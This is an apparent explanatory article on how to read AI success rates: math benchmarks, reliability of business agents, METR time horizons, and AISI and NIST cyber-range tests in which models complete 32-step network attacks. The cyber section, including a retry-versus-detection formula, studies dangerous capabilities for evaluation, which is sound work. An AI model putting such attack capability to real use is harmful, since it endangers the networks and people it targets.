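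### Ten problems that mathematicians had already solved

First Proof avoids impossible problems by using research questions that mathematicians have solved but not published. These questions are therefore not strictly open, but evaluators know roughly how difficult each one is.

The third set, in October 2026, had ten problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), five AI systems each got one attempt at every problem, and expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Unlike Lean, the referees could also assess how well an answer was written and whether it credited earlier work. To discourage guessing, the scoring penalized wrong answers more than blank ones.

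At least one system solved each of the ten problems, leaving aside poor writing and missing citations. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine. ProofCouncil is an academic team's scaffold that combines Astra with several other models. Astra solved seven by itself. Attempting all ten problems cost $36 with Astra and $1,888 with ProofCouncil, so the two extra solutions cost over $900 each. A system based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cost about $2,000 and solved none.

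The ever-solved share was therefore 100%, and the best system had solved all but one problem. In the second set, in June, seven of ten problems had been solved by at least one of four systems, by the organizers' count. Comparing the two sets is risky because the problems differed and ten is a small number, but the same academic scaffold and OpenAI's then-current model each solved two more problems in October.

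Astra's scores of 70% on First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős show how much a success rate on "research problems" depends on who chose them. Both scores are plausible measures of its ability in research mathematics. First Proof chose problems that an expert had solved with a fairly short argument, and let Astra write in ordinary language. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose problems that experts had mostly failed to solve for decades, and Astra had to write its proofs in Lean.

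### Was the problem easier than people thought?

When AI solves a famous problem, mathematicians sometimes conclude that the problem was easier than they had believed. There is a good statistical reason to suspect they are right. Suppose 10% of the problems on a list of apparently hard ones have a simple proof that everyone has missed. If a model solves 30% of those and 1% of the rest, it will solve about 4% of the list, close to Astra's actual score. About three quarters of the problems it solves will have a simple proof.

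Many of the first Erdős problems that AI solved fit this description. Bloom considers many of them obscure, with solutions that were straightforward modifications of known techniques. But he says several others, including the problem about distances in the plane, were famous and had been the subject of many papers. He chose the 68 conjectures in advance partly to keep mathematicians from judging a problem's difficulty only after seeing who solved it.

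The Erdős–Sós conjecture shows why the question has no simple answer. Astra's short proof counts certain orderings of a graph's points in two ways and shows that the totals conflict if a tree is missing. This argument was clearly hard to discover, since mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades without finding it. But because the proof is short, the problem can look easy in retrospect.

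A problem may also be easier for AI than for people. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organizers, said in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) that a system had solved one problem with a method that the problem's human authors had thought of but found too tedious. AI systems can also draw on more of the literature than any one person. For the problem about distances in the plane, the model applied deep results from number theory, which few specialists in such problems would have tried. According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), another organizer, Lauren Williams, doubted that the problems no system solved in June were necessarily harder than the others and thought they might simply be further from published work.

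A solution that relies on patience or a forgotten paper is evidence that the model can find others like it, but weaker evidence that it can invent a new method. Bloom wrote in his commentary for Epoch AI in the summer of 2026 that AI had so far made progress with existing techniques, often used creatively. His fellow board member Dan Romik expected AI breakthroughs over the following year to be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. That forecast already looks too cautious, because only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples and its proof about the zeta function ran to 199 pages.

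Bloom suggests judging a solution by whether its methods solve other problems or change how mathematicians understand a field. That may take years to become clear, but one early sign is whether other work uses the result. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the proof about the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues found that a follow-up paper had appeared within days.

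## For which decisions is the at-least-once rate the right number?

Which success rate people need depends mainly on whether they can recognize a success and how much a failure harms them. The at-least-once rate suits a mathematician with a proof checker, but not a company whose AI agent issues refunds to customers.

### Choosing among three models

Suppose a company is choosing among Kimi K3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra for customer service and office support. The table shows how many of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks each model completed, based on the 20 attempts per task in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The last column counts only tasks that the model completed in all 20 attempts. Kimi K3 has 68 of these, or 13.4% of the total. Its published pass^20 is higher, at 17.6%, because that figure gives partial credit for tasks with a few failures.

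| Model | At least once in 20 attempts | In an average run | In all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 476 | 291 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 462 | 331 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 360 | 296 | 231 |

The at-least-once rate is the right measure if the company wants one correct example of each task, to train its staff or a smaller model. It can make the attempts on copies of its databases, where mistakes do no damage, and use a program to pick out the successes. Kimi K3 comes first on this measure, but it costs more. At September 2026 prices, making all 20 attempts at every task would cost about $1,400 with Kimi K3 and $870 with GPT-5.4, so the 14 extra tasks Kimi K3 solves would cost about $38 each.

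If the agent gets one attempt at each request and employees correct its failures, the company should compare single-attempt rates. GPT-5.4 would leave 176 tasks to correct, Astra 211 and Kimi K3 216.

For unsupervised work, the best agent depends on which tasks a company hands over. If every failure does the same damage, the total damage depends only on the average number of failures, so GPT-5.4 is still the best choice for a company that hands over all 507 tasks. If the company first tests each kind of task and hands over only those that the agent completes every time, Astra is the better choice, with 231 tasks against 128 for GPT-5.4. The all-attempts rate also matters when one failure could be ruinous, or when a job has many steps that must all succeed.

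Twenty successes in a row are weak evidence for high reliability. A model that fails 14% of the time would produce such a streak about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator would need about 3,000 successes in a row on that task.

Claude Opus 5 would narrowly win both the one-attempt and the unsupervised comparisons if the company could also choose it. But these totals combine five kinds of business. On hotel bookings, Opus 5 succeeds on only 50% of single attempts, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4, so a hotel-booking service that picked the overall leader would get a worse agent for its work. On shop tasks, Kimi K3 has the highest score, at 82%.

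### When one success may be enough to cause harm

Someone who wants to misuse a model may be able to try many times and may need only one success, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities have good reason to report even rare successes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. NIST, the US government's standards institute, used the same range to test Kimi K3. The table gives the number of attempts in which each model completed all 32 steps, with the 95% confidence interval for its success rate.

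| Model | Tested by | Complete successes | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | NIST | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be chance. The article also reports AISI's average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for an earlier version of Mythos Preview on separate, narrower expert-level tasks. These averages are suitable for comparing models, but they don't show whether a model can complete a long attack from beginning to end.

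Kimi K3 reached step 17 on the range on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5, so NIST placed it well below them. But NIST also took its one complete success as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own. Both conclusions are reasonable. A model is very unlikely to complete 32 steps by guessing, and if Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Because anyone can download the model, its developer can't limit the number of attempts.

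Repeated failure is much weaker evidence of safety. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of 26%. At that rate, another ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. No model had completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", when Digital Watch reported on GPT-5.5, but the newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results may well exaggerate the danger. The tests begin after an attacker has gained access to the network, and AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. A failed attempt in the test wastes only computing power, and NIST allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Against a real target, a failure could alert the defenders and end the attack.

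A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads to detection that stops all further attempts. Someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

An attacker who succeeds on 10% of attempts and faces no risk of detection will eventually succeed by retrying. If defenders detect one failure in ten, and detection ends the attack, the chance of eventual success falls to 53%. It falls to 18% if they detect half of the failures, and to 10%, the single-attempt rate, if they detect all of them. Real defenses would probably also lower the success rate of each attempt.

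The calculation assumes that detection stops the attacker, but a detected attacker may be able to move on to another target. It also doesn't apply when a misuser's failures stay on their own computer and alert nobody. The misuser still has to recognize a success, though, and if that takes expert knowledge or expensive testing, many wrong answers could make the occasional correct one hard to use.

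Other risks depend on reliability. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but METR judged it unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research and development projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability from these tasks alone, so it also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic. For this risk, a first solution to a hard task is a reason to test further, but it doesn't show that the model could sustain a long project without help.

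### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's best-known measure shows how strongly a claim about capability depends on the success rate required. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, usually by paying professionals to do it. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. For any required success rate p, METR (2026) gives the horizon as

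h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.81, and the formula then gives the other rows of the table.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
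|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours | calculated from the formula |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 minutes | calculated from the formula |
| 99% | 29 seconds | calculated from the formula |

The same model can therefore do "two-hour tasks" or "half-minute tasks", depending on how often it has to succeed. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

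A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its at-least-once rate on these tasks was about 67%, and its all-attempts rate was about 33%. With a 50% chance on every task, those rates would have been 98% and 2% over six attempts. Because success rates vary so much between tasks, a user can't count on retries to get GPT-5 to complete most 12-hour tasks, even if its average success rate on them is 20%.

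The exact horizons are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in the range where difficulty is nearly flat, so a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

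The times humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if these times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time was more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

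Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR has few very long tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports an 80% horizon of over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May 2026. That is more than seven times GPT-5's 80% horizon, but the comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

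Time horizons may be much shorter for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolation gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates from the companies' data were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. When he compared the same models, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold.

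The 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. A company that needs 80% or 99% reliability should therefore measure it on its own tasks.

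### What to publish with an ever-solved share

A reader who sees only that AI systems have solved 57% of a benchmark's problems at least once can't tell which of these uses the number supports. An evaluator can make the number much more informative by publishing seven other things with it.

| Information | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | More attempts can only raise the share, so a figure from ten attempts per problem isn't comparable with one from a hundred. |
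| Systems included | Different systems solve different problems, so the combined share may be higher than any one of them could reach. |
| Budget per attempt | A model that always runs out of tokens will fail however often it tries. Readers also need the budget to estimate the cost of a success. |
| Tools | Web search or mathematical software can make a problem solvable without any change to the model. Search may also let the model find a published answer. |
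| Chance of a correct guess | Lucky guesses add up over many attempts. |
| Estimated share of faulty problems | Faults can hide how close models are to the ceiling. |
| Successes and attempts for each system on each problem | These counts separate problems that a system solves regularly from those it has solved once. |

Of these, the counts for each problem are the most useful. Suppose one model makes a hundred attempts at each of a hundred problems and solves 57 of them at least once. Its average score could be anywhere from 0.57%, if it solved each of the 57 exactly once, to 57%, if it solved them every time. With the counts, readers can calculate the average score, estimate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to a hundred, and recalculate everything without a problem that later turns out to be faulty.
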